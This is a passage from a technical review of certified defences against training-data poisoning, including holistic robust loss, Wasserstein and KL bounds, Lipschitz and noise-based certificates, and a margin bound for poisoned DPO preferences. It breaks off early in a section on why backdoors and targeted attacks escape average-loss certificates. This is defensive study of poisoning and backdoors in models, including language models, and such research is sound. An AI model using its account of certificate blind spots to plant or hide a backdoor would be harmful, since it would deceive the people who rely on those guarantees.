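A KL ball of radius r around G′ contains distributions that reweight the points in G′. They can also put mass m on points that G′ lacks, which makes the KL divergence from G′ at least −log(1 − m). With a radius of 0.1, the opponent can therefore put up to 9.5% of the mass on a new example.

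The holistic robust loss is the worst-case loss when the opponent uses both balls in turn:

$$L_{\mathrm{HR}}(\theta)=\sup\Big\{\mathbb{E}_G\big[\ell(\theta;Z)\big]:\ \mathrm{LP}_\epsilon(\hat D_n,G')\le\beta\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{KL}(G',G)\le r\ \text{ for some }G'\Big\}$$

The balls are applied in the reverse order of the steps that produced the data. The Lévy-Prokhorov ball goes from the poisoned training set D̂ₙ back to the clean sample, and the KL ball goes from that sample back to the distribution behind it. This order suits an attacker who has seen the sample. The companion paper, *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (2022), uses the opposite order for an attacker who fixes the poison before seeing the sample, as in Farokhi's mixture model.

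### Theorem 4.1 and the number of weights

Suppose that the attacker poisons fewer than a fraction β of n independent training examples, and that any perturbations at test time stay strictly within ε. Write L_test(θ) for the expected loss on new examples after those perturbations, which is the clean risk if there are none. Theorem 4.1 states that

$$\Pr\Big[L_{\mathrm{HR}}(\theta)\ge L_{\mathrm{test}}(\theta)\ \text{ for every }\theta\Big]\ \ge\ 1-e^{-rn+O(1)}$$

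where O(1) stands for a quantity that stays bounded as n grows.

The proof is a containment argument, like Farokhi's, so the bound does not depend on the number of weights, unlike Sinha and colleagues' bound, whose error term grows with that number. Bennouna and colleagues also prove a form of tightness. If a loss is smaller than theirs anywhere, then for some clean distribution and some attacker it must fail more often than the rate e^(−rn) allows.

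The finite-sample version of the theorem shows what the O(1) term contains. The probability of failure is at most

$$\Big(\frac4\delta\Big)^{m(\delta)}e^{-rn}$$

where m(δ) is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover the space of possible examples. The margin δ is a safety allowance. The true poisoned fraction can be at most β − δ, and the perturbations at most ε − δ. Some margin is necessary because the KL divergence from a finite sample to a continuous distribution is infinite. Allowing each point to move slightly gets round this.

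For photographs, m(δ) is very large. Two images more than 2δ apart cannot share a ball, so if the n clean training images are all that far apart, m(δ) is at least n. The failure bound is then at least (4/δ)ⁿe^(−rn), which is below 1 only if r exceeds log(4/δ). Collecting more photographs doesn't lower this threshold until they start to resemble each other closely. Since δ cannot exceed β, a defender who sets β = 0.2 needs r above log 20 ≈ 3. A KL ball of that radius lets the opponent put 95% of the mass on the worst possible example, so the bound is close to the highest possible loss. Bennouna and colleagues used values of r up to 0.25.

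The theorem's bound therefore does not depend on network size, but it again depends on the dimension of the data, like the earlier bound based on covering the sample space.

### Computing the loss

The companion paper derives a simple form for the worst case when r = 0. The opponent removes the fraction β of examples with the lowest losses and moves their mass to an example where the network's loss is the highest possible, M(θ). It then perturbs each remaining example within ε. The worst-case loss is (1 − β) times the CVaR of the perturbed losses, plus βM(θ).

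Suppose ten training examples have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, with β = 10%, ε = 0 and a cap of 6.9 on the loss. The opponent replaces the 0.1 with 6.9, which raises the average from 0.55 to 1.23. The counting argument used earlier for replaced images gives a bound of 0.55 + 0.69 = 1.24. The Lévy-Prokhorov bound is the exact version of that argument, and the companion paper proves that no smaller bound is valid against every attack of this kind.

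For a positive r, the opponent's problem is still finite. Let ℓᵢ be the highest loss within ε of example i. Then

$$L_{\mathrm{HR}}(\theta)=\max_{s,q,w\ge0}\ \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\ell_i+w_0\,M(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{cases}q_i+s_i=1/n\ \text{ for } i\ge1,\quad \sum_{i=1}^n s_i\le\beta\\ \sum_{i=0}^n q_i=\sum_{i=0}^n w_i=1\\ \sum_{i=0}^n q_i\log(q_i/w_i)\le r\end{cases}$$

The opponent moves mass sᵢ from each example i to the worst possible example, which has index 0, leaving the weights qᵢ. It then changes these weights to wᵢ within the KL budget. This problem is convex in the weights, and standard solvers handle it, even though the loss is not convex in the network's parameters.

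Training runs on small batches of images. For each batch, the algorithm

1. searches for the worst perturbation of each image by projected gradient ascent,
2. takes the highest loss found in the batch as a substitute for M(θ),
3. solves the program above for the weights, and
4. updates the network using the weighted sum of the losses.

With β = r = 0, all the weights are equal and the procedure is ordinary adversarial training. With β = 10%, r = 0 and a batch of 128 images, the easiest 12 images get no weight and a thirteenth loses most of its weight. The hardest image gets 10.8% of the total weight instead of 0.8%.

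The additional work is relatively small for a large network, because the program's size depends only on the batch. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 2.75 minutes, compared with 2.60 for adversarial training. The increase was also below 6% for two networks on Tiny ImageNet. For a small network on MNIST, however, the time per epoch rose from 0.28 to 1.30 minutes. Adversarial training is itself much slower than ordinary training, which took 0.24 minutes per epoch on CIFAR-10.

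### Results with flipped labels

In the main poisoning experiment, Bennouna and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on a random quarter of CIFAR-10 after flipping 10% of the labels to random wrong classes. They repeated this ten times. In a harder version, they also perturbed the test images by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.1. The table gives average test error, with the worst of the ten trials in brackets.

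| Training method | All data, no attack | Quarter of data, 10% flipped | Same, with perturbed test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic robust | 9.0% | 25.3% (27.1%) | 36.6% (38.9%) |
| Total-variation DRO | 9.8% | 25.3% (27.1%) | 50.6% (54.4%) |
| KL DRO | 9.0% | 28.4% (31.5%) | 49.9% (54.7%) |
| Ordinary | 9.4% | 28.8% (30.5%) | 52.2% (55.5%) |
| Adversarial | 10.6% | 30.1% (32.4%) | 40.6% (41.7%) |
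| Partition aggregation | 15.6% | 35.4% (37.9%) | 49.6% (51.4%) |

With flipped labels, even the worst trial of holistic training had a lower error than the average for ordinary training. But total-variation DRO, the special case with ε = 0 and r = 0, had exactly the same average and worst-trial errors as holistic training. The researchers chose all three parameters by validation, which probably led them to set ε and r to zero here. The full method's advantage is clearer in the last column, where the data had every problem at once.

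The comparison with partition aggregation is less informative than it looks. That defence splits the data into parts and trains a separate network on each. Here it split 12,500 images into at least five parts, so each network was trained on at most 2,500. The defence already performed worse without an attack. It is also designed to certify individual predictions, and average error does not measure how well it does that.

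The table also doesn't show how much of the error comes from the flipped labels. The error of ordinary training rose from 9.4% to 28.8% when the researchers removed three quarters of the data and flipped labels, but the table has no result for the smaller dataset with correct labels. In a separate experiment, they flipped 5%, 10% or 25% of the labels. A positive β lowered the test loss, especially when more labels were flipped, but too large a β made the network too conservative and worsened its performance.

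### What the word "certified" covers

The documentation for the researchers' software library, *Holistic Robust Neural Networks*, describes the method as certified when the attacker corrupts up to a fraction β of the data. This is true of the exact loss in the theorem, though the theorem's constant is enormous. The trained networks have a weaker guarantee because the algorithm computes a value below the exact loss.

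The largest gap comes from replacing M(θ) with the highest loss in the batch. In the example with ten losses, the highest observed loss is 1.0, so the computed bound is 0.64 instead of 1.23. If the attacker replaced the easiest example and its clean original has a loss of 3, the average clean loss is 0.84, which is within the exact bound but exceeds the computed one.

Gradient search can miss the worst perturbation, which also makes the result too low. Splitting the data into batches has the same effect, because the opponent gets a separate budget for each batch and cannot use the combined budget on the hardest part of the dataset.

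Cross-entropy, the loss in these experiments, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It has no upper limit across all networks, and although a fixed network on a bounded range of images does have a highest loss, it can be very large and is hard to find. A trainer could mix the predictions with 1% of a uniform guess, as before, and use the resulting cap of 6.9 for M(θ). The bound would then be valid but high. With β = 0.1 and r = 0.1, the opponent can put 28% of the mass on the worst example, so even a network with zero training loss could have a bound of about 1.95, compared with a loss of 2.3 for random guessing.

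Theorem 4.1 also gives no guarantee for the networks trained on poisoned data if validation did select r = 0 and ε = 0. At r = 0 the probability in the theorem has no term that falls with n, and ε = 0 leaves no room for the margin. The theorem also requires the poisoned fraction to be strictly below β. With exactly 10% of the labels flipped, only the largest β on the researchers' grid, 0.2, meets that condition, and validation may not select it because it chooses β for performance.

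Bennouna and colleagues also tested the bound empirically. In the experiment that combined all the problems, the holistic training loss was generally above the adversarial test loss, while the other methods' training losses were not. This is encouraging evidence about random flips, but no experiment included an attacker who chose the flips to do the most damage.

For ε = 0, counting errors as in the MNIST example still gives a valid bound on the trained network's error on the clean training set. If at most 10% of the examples were changed, the bound is the observed training error plus 10 percentage points. A network that memorizes every flipped label reaches this bound.

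### Why up-weighting hard examples may have helped

A flipped label usually produces a high loss, so holistic training gives extra weight to the examples a defender would like to ignore. The companion paper acknowledges that this is the opposite of robust statistics, but argues that looking for outliers makes sense only with assumptions about the clean distribution, such as bounded variance, and the paper makes no such assumptions. This argument justifies the loss as a bound but does not explain the lower test error.

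Part of the explanation may be that random flips do not push the network in any consistent direction. Suppose that in a group of nearly identical images, 90% have the right label and 10% have random wrong ones. Ordinary training would ideally give the right class a probability of 90%. With β = 10%, the opponent moves a tenth of the weight from right labels to wrong ones, and the ideal probability falls to 80%. The network is less confident but still chooses the same class.

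The defence could make predictions worse under a coordinated attack. Suppose white cats make up a tenth of the data and the attacker relabels 40% of them as dogs, which poisons only 4% of the dataset. Ordinary training would still favour "cat", with a probability of 60%. But if white cats are the hardest part of the data, an opponent with β = 10% can add weight to whichever label the network fits worse. The network's best response is to give each label 50%, so it no longer makes the correct prediction.

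Random flips are also a fairly mild test for other methods. *rSDNet* (2026) proves an excess-risk bound for a different robust loss under uniform label noise that, for ten classes, holds at any noise rate below 90%. *PENEX* (2025) introduces a loss modelled on AdaBoost, an algorithm that gives misclassified examples more weight. With 20% or 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels randomly wrong, this loss beat most alternatives on most measures. Training that emphasises hard examples can therefore tolerate label noise, at least when the noise is random.

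The length of training may also matter. According to *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026), clean labels dominate the early part of training, and networks may memorize the wrong ones later. Bennouna and colleagues trained for 300 epochs without weight decay, a common form of regularization, so the network had plenty of time to memorize wrong labels under ordinary training. Holistic training puts less weight on examples the network already fits well, which could slow the growth of overconfidence, but more weight on wrong labels, which could speed up memorization. The experiments do not separate these effects.

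The main poisoning table has no early-stopping baseline, which would have been a useful comparison. In an experiment on robust overfitting, with clean training labels and test perturbations of 8/255, adversarial training ended with an error of 53.9% and holistic training with 49.6%, while adversarial training with early stopping reached 46.9%. Early stopping may therefore achieve some of the gain in the poisoning table with less computation.

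### Later work

*Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (Bennouna, Van Parys and Lucas, 2025), the later version of the companion paper, adds neural networks trained on healthcare data with noise, labelling errors and few examples. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the CIFAR-10 poisoning results.

The nearest independent evidence comes from Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), who compared related techniques on ResNet-18 in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*. They trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested on images with corruptions such as blur or noise. When they chose settings on clean validation data, perturbing the training inputs by gradient search reduced the error from 25.1% to 19.5%, while KL reweighting gave 26.0%. The experiment tests shift after training, but the weak result for KL reweighting resembles its small effect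 on flipped labels in the 2023 experiments. Like Blanchet and colleagues, they recommend optimism for contamination that a learner might correct.

Other researchers have used the Lévy-Prokhorov set mainly for conformal prediction. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses it for safe planning when the environment changes, and *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* strengthens an existing coverage guarantee so that it holds with high probability over the calibration sample. In both papers, the set covers a shift that happens after training, and the calibration data are clean.

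## Computing the bound for large neural networks

The containment argument holds for a network of any size, whether or not its loss is convex. The difficulty is computing the worst-case loss, or a provable upper bound on it. Methods for deep networks tend to produce either an estimate that may be below the worst-case loss, and so is not a certificate, or a valid bound that is higher than the loss from random guessing.

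### Why ReLU networks make the search hard

A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for networks of such units is NP-hard, because a small ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. No efficient method can therefore solve every case unless P = NP.

Take a row of switches and a list of requirements, each of which names three switch settings and demands at least one of them, such as "switch 1 on, switch 4 off or switch 7 on". Deciding whether some setting of the switches meets every requirement is a famous NP-hard problem called 3-SAT. Let the input xⱼ, between 0 and 1, represent switch j, and let s_c(x) add up xⱼ for each "on" in requirement c and 1 − xⱼ for each "off". A network with one hidden layer can compute

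$$F(x)=\sum_c\big[1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-s_c(x))\big]-K\sum_j\big[x_j-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_j-1)\big]$$

When every switch is fully on or off, the first sum counts the requirements that hold and the second sum is zero. The second sum penalises any switch set between 0 and 1. If K is at least the number of requirements that mention any one switch, rounding such a switch to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers F. The maximum of F is therefore the largest number of requirements that can hold at once, and anyone who could always find it could solve 3-SAT. If F is the network's score for a wrong class, finding the worst input means solving this 3-SAT problem.

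Penalising squared distance with a weight γ does not help. If the search starts with every coordinate at one half, all corners of the cube are equally far away and receive the same penalty, so a larger K keeps the maximum at a corner. Sinha and colleagues' method avoids the problem only because it requires a smooth loss, which limits how quickly the network's gradient can change.

This applies to the hardest networks, and a trained image classifier may be easier. It also does not rule out an upper bound that is quick to compute and close enough to be useful.

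### Gradient search gives a number that is too low

Gradient search can stop at a local peak, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the worst case.

An attack can fall well short of the worst case. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a gradient attack that spreads a W₂ budget unevenly over a set of images. On CIFAR-10 test images, with a radius of 8/255 and distance measured by the largest change to any colour value, it reduces the accuracy of one WideResNet-28-10 classifier from 92.4% to 52.0%. *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack that reduces it to 36.9% within the same Wasserstein ball. A guarantee of 52.0% would therefore have been too high by at least 15 percentage points.

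The newer attack does better partly because it can split an image's probability mass, leaving some in place and moving the rest. It also estimates how far each image is from being misclassified and uses the budget on the closest ones. A stronger attack may exist, so 36.9% is not a guarantee either.

### Multiplying the layers' norms

The Lipschitz bound used for linear models avoids the search by adding ρL to the average training loss, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. For a deep network, the simplest upper limit on L comes from multiplying the norms of the layers' weight matrices. Each norm is the most that its layer can stretch a vector, and ReLU never increases distances, so the product limits how much the network can stretch a change in the input.

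The product can be far too high. Consider a network with two inputs and ten layers that alternate between the matrices

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

with a ReLU between consecutive layers. Each matrix has norm 2, so the product is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. But A doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and B does the reverse. After ten layers, positive inputs come out unchanged and negative ones become zero, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The product assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most.

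For cross-entropy loss and Euclidean distance, the loss can change at most √2 times as fast as the network's outputs. If the product of the layer norms is 1,024, the loss therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 1,448. Two CIFAR-10 images are at most 55.4 apart, so replacing 1% of the images while keeping their labels moves the data by at most 0.554 in W₁. The bound then adds about 802 to the training loss, while assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a loss of about 2.3. To add less than 2.3, the norms of the ten layers would need a geometric mean below about 1.11.

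Some researchers therefore build the limit into the network. *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (2018) relates such constraints directly to distributional robustness, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) surveys ten years of networks designed to be certifiable in this way. If every layer has norm at most 1, the loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2, however deep the network is. However, the outputs of such a network change slowly as its input changes, so it cannot classify two nearby images from different classes both correctly and with high confidence.

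### Exact Lipschitz constants

Le and colleagues replace the product with an exact constant for the network. Each ReLU is either on or off at a given input. As long as no unit switches, the network is linear, with the matrix

$$J_D=W_{H+1}D_HW_H\cdots D_1W_1$$

where W₁, …, W_{H+1} are the weight matrices and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The network's Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of J_D over all on-off patterns that can occur, a result they take from *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020). For the ten-layer example, this gives 1 instead of 1,024.

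The bound is hard to compute for large networks because they can have too many patterns to check. Le and colleagues illustrate it on a classifier with two inputs, two classes and one hidden layer of eight units. The eight units divide the input plane into at most 37 regions, each with one pattern, so a computer can check every pattern. A layer of 1,000 units can have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰¹, if the input has at least 1,000 dimensions. The result can fairly be called tractable for the small example, but not for an image classifier.

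In the small example, the upper bound matches a lower bound that the paper constructs by moving a little probability mass very far in the steepest direction. The bounds match only if the mass stays in the same linear region however far it moves. Colour values have a fixed range, which limits how far the mass can move, so for images the upper bound is still valid but may be too high.

#### Smooth activations and Transformers

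Le and colleagues extend the upper bound to networks with GELU and SiLU, smooth activations common in Transformers. For these networks, the constant depends on the largest norm of the network's derivative over all inputs, and finding that maximum requires another difficult search.

They also state a lower bound for smooth networks, but it cannot hold in general because it grows without limit as the radius grows, while the loss of a network whose outputs level off has a maximum. The upper bound does not depend on this lower bound.

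For Transformers, the bound is again a product. Each of the H blocks contributes two factors, one for attention and one for a small feedforward network. Each factor is 1 plus a product of Lipschitz constants, because the block adds its result to its input. Even if every such product were 1, the bound for a 12-block model would be 2²⁴, or about 17 million. The known bound for attention also grows with the square root of the input length n, so the total grows like n^(H/2). For 12 blocks and an input length of 1,000, n^(H/2) is 10¹⁸.

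#### When the exact constant is still too high

The Lipschitz constant of a loss is its steepest slope anywhere, which may be irrelevant to the training data. Le and colleagues give an example with a single data point at 2 and a loss that has slope 1 between 0 and 1 and slope 1/2 beyond. The Lipschitz constant is 1, but the opponent can raise the loss by only half the radius.

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) uses this fact to obtain a tighter bound. Let g(t) be the largest increase in loss that can result from moving any one training example by at most t. For a W₁ ball, the height at ρ of the lowest concave curve on or above g is an upper bound on the increase in the average loss. In the example, this gives ρ/2, the exact answer. The bound also applies to losses with no finite Lipschitz constant.

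Computing the curve for a network still requires finding the worst perturbation at each distance, so Chu also derives a looser version that a trainer can calculate layer by layer. In a regression experiment, this looser version was tighter than the Lipschitz bound.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks* rewrites the non-convex training problem for a ReLU network with one hidden layer as a convex program, which fits the W₁ framework. Unlike most papers in this group, it explicitly addresses corrupted datasets. Its method does not extend to deep networks.

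### Averaging over noise

Adding noise to the input and averaging the loss makes the loss a smooth function of the input for any network. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) uses this to apply Sinha and colleagues' method to ReLU networks. If the loss lies between 0 and M and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the gradient of the averaged loss changes by at most 2M/σ² per unit of movement in the input. A large enough penalty γ on moving the input then ensures that the averaged loss minus the penalty has a single maximum, whatever the network's architecture.

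The required penalty γ is very large. With a cap of M = 6.9 and σ = 0.1, the default noise level in the experiments, the smoothness constant is 1,380, so γ must exceed half of that, or 690. Yang and colleagues used values of γ from 0.25 to 5. Their theorem therefore does not guarantee that the inner maximisation has a single peak at those settings, and they approximate the maximum with a few gradient steps, four by default. At γ = 690, an attacker who moves every image by only 0.05 adds 690 × 0.05² ≈ 1.7 to the bound.

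A separate problem is that their definition of the ball counts the noise as transport. At σ = 0.1, noise alone moves a CIFAR-10 image by a mean squared distance of 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 30.7. The largest radius they report for CIFAR-10 is 1.53, or 2.3 when squared. No noisy distribution is that close to the training images, so a ball of that size around them is empty and a bound over it guarantees nothing. A defender can fix this by applying the surrogate to the averaged loss and counting only the attacker's changes as transport.

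The approach did well as a training method. A ResNet-18 trained this way had 66.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a gradient attack of Euclidean size 0.92, compared with 50.4% for TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training. But these figures measure accuracy under one attack and are not certified bounds. Yang and colleagues plot the certificate for a three-layer network on MNIST.

#### A noise bound without a search

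The argument behind Kumar and colleagues' limit on unlearnability also gives a simpler certificate for the loss. If the loss lies between 0 and M and the clean data are within a W₁ distance ρ of the poisoned data, then

$$\text{clean loss}\ \le\ \text{poisoned loss}+M\,\mathrm{erf}\!\Big(\frac{\rho}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\Big)$$

where both losses are averages over the noise. The trainer can estimate the poisoned loss by sampling, with a small statistical allowance. As with the accuracy bound, there is no inner maximum to compute, but the network has to classify noisy images.

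### First-order estimates

Bai and colleagues' 2023 paper approximates the worst case from the gradient of the loss at each example. Write V(δ) for the worst-case loss over a W₂ ball of radius δ. Then

$$V(\delta)=V(0)+\delta\,\Upsilon+o(\delta),\qquad \Upsilon=\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

Here Υ is the root mean square size of the gradient, and o(δ) is an error that becomes negligible relative to the radius δ as δ shrinks to zero. The formula does not bound the error at any particular radius. In the earlier example of a single point at 3 with loss z², the gradient is 6, so the estimate at radius 1 is 9 + 6 = 15, while the true worst case is 16.

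The error can be much larger when the model is confident. With logistic loss and a margin of 10, the slope is about 0.00005. If the example moves until its margin is −10, the estimated increase in loss is 0.001, but the loss rises to 10. An attacker who replaces a few images makes this kind of long move.

#### Lower bounds that turn out too high

Bai and colleagues use the formula to estimate how much of its accuracy a network keeps under attack. If W is the average loss on misclassified images, the estimated share is

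$$\frac{W-V(\delta)}{W-V(0)}$$

with the first-order value in place of V(δ). They call this a lower bound and tested it on networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers. It is very fast. For 100 images and a WideResNet-70-16, their upper and lower estimates together took 1.5 seconds, while AutoAttack took 2,369 seconds.

At an attack size of 8/255, some of the lower bounds were higher than the share of accuracy the network kept under an actual attack. The network's true robustness can be no higher than that share, so these bounds were false. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their results are valid only for small attacks and warn against using them outside that range.

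#### Turning the estimate into a bound

A limit on curvature would fix the problem. If the gradient changes by at most H per unit of Euclidean distance, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$V(\delta)\ \le\ V(0)+\delta\,\Upsilon+\tfrac12H\delta^2$$

For the loss z², H is 2 and the bound is 9 + 6 + 1 = 16, which is exact. For most deep networks nobody knows a useful H, but a lemma by Yang and colleagues gives one for a loss averaged over noise. With M = 6.9 and σ = 0.4, H is about 86. If an attacker moves every image by 0.05, the bound's last term is only 0.11. If the attacker replaces 0.01% of CIFAR-10 images, the W₂ radius is 0.554 and the last term is 13.

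#### The 2025 training method

*Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) turns the first-order attack into a training method. Bai, He and colleagues trained five robust classifiers, all WideResNet-28-10 or 34-10 networks, for up to 20 more epochs on CIFAR-10 images perturbed within a W₂ budget of 8/255. They estimated Υ from a random 10% of the training set because computing it over the full set after every update would be too slow.

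Accuracy under the W₂ attack rose by 1.2 to 9.7 percentage points across the five networks, reaching 50.5% to 58.0%. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell by 1.0 to 3.6 points. The three networks that had originally been trained on extra data also became slightly weaker against ordinary attacks with a fixed limit per image.

These results are for the 2023 attack. A stronger attack by Le and colleagues reduced the accuracy of two of the original networks by a further 12 and 15 points. The fine-tuned networks may be more robust than the originals, but the method gives no certified accuracy for them.

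### Putting poisoned data at the centre

Most of these papers study attacks on test images or other shifts after training. Their upper bounds hold wherever the Wasserstein ball is centred, so a defender can centre it on the poisoned training set. Sinha and colleagues, Bai and colleagues, and Le and colleagues all set the transport cost of changing a label to infinity, so their certificates do not cover label flips that change the class counts.

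The table shows how much several methods would add to the average loss for two attacks on CIFAR-10 that leave the labels unchanged. Distances are Euclidean, and the rows for noise and counting assume the loss is at most 6.9.

| Method | 1% of images replaced | Every image changed by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten layers of norm 2, norms multiplied | 802 | 724 |
| Ten layers of norm 1, norms multiplied | 0.78 | 0.71 |
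| Averaging over noise with σ = 0.4 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Counting the changed images | 0.069 | 6.9 |

Only the network with limited norms gets a useful bound for small changes to every image. For replaced images, counting gives a tighter bound than any of the transport methods. A Lipschitz bound adds LβΔ and counting adds βM, so the Lipschitz bound is lower only if L is below M/Δ. Here M/Δ is 6.9/55.4 ≈ 0.12, and a Lipschitz constant below that is too small for a classifier that has to tell similar images apart.

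A more accurate calculation of the worst case would not change this, because the ball contains distributions that are much more damaging than the one the attack produces. Le and colleagues' results for the WideResNet-28-10 described above show how much worse these can be. The distance in the next table is the largest change to any colour value, which is at most 1. A W₁ ball of radius 8/255 therefore allows up to 3.1% of the images to be replaced, and a W₂ ball of the same radius allows up to (8/255)², or 0.1%.

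| Ball of radius 8/255 | Share of images an attacker can replace | Lowest accuracy an attack found | Accuracy guaranteed by counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| W∞ | none | 67.2% | none |
| W₂ | 0.1% | 36.9% | 92.3% |
| W₁ | 3.1% | 23.8% | 89.3% |

The accuracy column describes test images. If the same images were the poisoned dataset, no W₁ certificate at this radius could guarantee more than 23.8% accuracy on their clean versions, while a bound based on the number of replaced images guarantees 89.3%. The W₁ guarantee is weaker because the adversary can make small changes to most of the images, many of which lie close to a decision boundary, rather than concentrating the changes on a few.

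All three balls also cover an attacker who changes every image by up to 8/255, against whom counting gives no guarantee.

### The largest network with a certificate

Le and colleagues tested networks as large as WideResNet-94-16 on CIFAR-10 and Swin-L, a vision Transformer, on ImageNet. Their attack within a W₁ ball of radius 4/255 reduced Swin-L's accuracy from 78.6% to 18.0%. They report no certified accuracy for either network.

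The largest networks with a published, non-trivial certificate curve for the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball seem to be the small convolutional networks that Sinha et al. and Yang et al. trained on MNIST. Those curves depend on gradient search, and Sinha et al.'s curve leaves out the statistical error. The fully computed example from Le et al. has eight hidden units. Weber et al. could not apply the Wasserstein certificates to their larger experiments because of the certificates' assumptions, so they compared them on synthetic data with fully connected networks.

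Kumar and colleagues' certificate for CIFAR-10 is the main exception. It bounds accuracy rather than loss. Its proof treats the network as a black box, so the certificate would hold for a network of any size, but it is limited by how much noise the classifier can tolerate.

### Covering numbers for modern models

These bounds still need a generalization term to cover new images. In Sinha and colleagues' certificate, this term is of order √(k/n) for k parameters and n examples.

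| Model and training data | Parameters per example | √(k/n) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 50,000 images | 220 | 15 |
| WideResNet-28-10, 50,000 images | 730 | 27 |
| Language model with 10 billion parameters, 10 billion documents | 1 | 1 |

The language model in the last row is hypothetical. The theorem requires independent examples, and neighbouring words in a document depend on each other, so the tokens (words or parts of words) can't be counted as separate examples. If the documents average 1,000 tokens, the training set has 10 trillion tokens, and counting each one would wrongly reduce √(k/n) to 0.03. Even whole documents are not fully independent, since those on the web are often copies of one another.

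Bai and colleagues' 2023 paper avoids covering numbers by requiring the ball to contain the true distribution, but this requirement brings back the sampling error of order n^(−1/d), which is about 0.996 for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Since no colour value can change by more than 1, a ball of that radius would contain almost every possible set of images with the same class counts.

Chu's analysis shows that the extra complexity from adversarial perturbations need not grow with a network's depth or width. However, the sampling term in the analysis again shrinks at the rate n^(−1/d).

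### What distance between documents could mean

For images, a small Euclidean distance usually means a change that people barely notice. There is no equally natural distance for text.

One option is edit distance, the number of tokens that an attacker has to change. It is easy to measure but ignores meaning, since adding "not" to an instruction can reverse it but counts as a single edit. The inner search is also hard because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 1,000-token document has about 50 million variants with one token replaced and about 10¹⁵ with two.

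Edit distance also gives a loose bound for replaced documents. Replacing 1% of documents of this length moves the data by up to 10 edits per document on average. The W₁ ball therefore also includes attacks that change ten tokens in every document, and each change can disrupt the model's predictions for later tokens too.

A defender could instead measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. Gradient search then works, and a bound over all points in that space also holds for real text. But most of those points do not correspond to any text, and the Lipschitz bounds for Transformers are extremely large. Embeddings of whole documents from a separate model might reflect meaning better. But if two different documents have the same embedding, the opponent can swap them without adding to the measured distance, even if the language model has a much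 higher loss on one of them.

The simplest choice is to set the distance between any two different documents to 1. The W₁ distance then equals total variation, and the certificate requires only the fraction of documents replaced and a limit on the loss. Suppose an attacker replaces 250 documents out of 100 million, and the trainer mixes the model's predictions with 1% of a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens. The loss per token is then at most about 15.4, so if all documents have equal weight, the average loss on the clean data exceeds that on the poisoned data by less than 0.0001. The bound is this small for a model of any size, but it does not rule out a backdoor, because a backdoor barely changes average loss.

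### Preference tuning

Researchers have applied Wasserstein DRO to language models mainly in preference tuning, which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this using pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labelled with the answer an annotator chose. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces two versions of DPO, one with a Wasserstein ball and one with a KL ball. Both are meant for cases where users' preferences differ from those of the annotators.

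The paper derives gradient methods that fit into existing training software, because the usual approach of alternating between the model's updates and the opponent's is unstable and impractical for large language models. In its experiments, standard DPO got worse when the preferences used for evaluation differed from those used for training, and both robust versions did better.

The theory covers a simpler case, log-linear policies, in which the probability of an answer depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. The error in the robust model's estimated weights shrinks at the rate n^(−1/4), where n is the number of training examples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. This result does not address the clean loss after poisoning. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses an online method for robust alignment. There seems to be no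 published Wasserstein certificate for a language model tuned on poisoned preferences.

For an attacker who only swaps preferences, the trainer can compute a bound without any distance between texts. DPO uses the logistic loss of a margin, which is positive when the model favours the recorded answer. As with the spam filter, reversing the record raises the loss by exactly the margin. If the attacker swapped at most a fraction β of n pairs, then

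$$\text{clean loss}\ \le\ \text{poisoned loss}+\frac1n\sum_{i\in T}\max(0,\,m_i)$$

where mᵢ is the margin for pair i and T contains the βn pairs with the largest margins. If β is 1% and those margins average 5, the bound is 0.05 above the training loss. The trainer only has to sort the margins, so the calculation works for the largest language models. It applies to the clean versions of the training pairs, and an attacker who can also rewrite the answers is outside its limit.

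## Backdoors and targeted attacks that an average-loss bound misses

The bounds so far limit a model's average loss on clean data. Backdoors and targeted attacks barely change that loss, so they can succeed completely while the certificate remains true.

### What a low average allows

Let C be the certified bound on the clean risk, and take any group of inputs that has probability m under the clean distribution. If the loss is never negative, m times the group's average loss cannot exceed the clean risk, so

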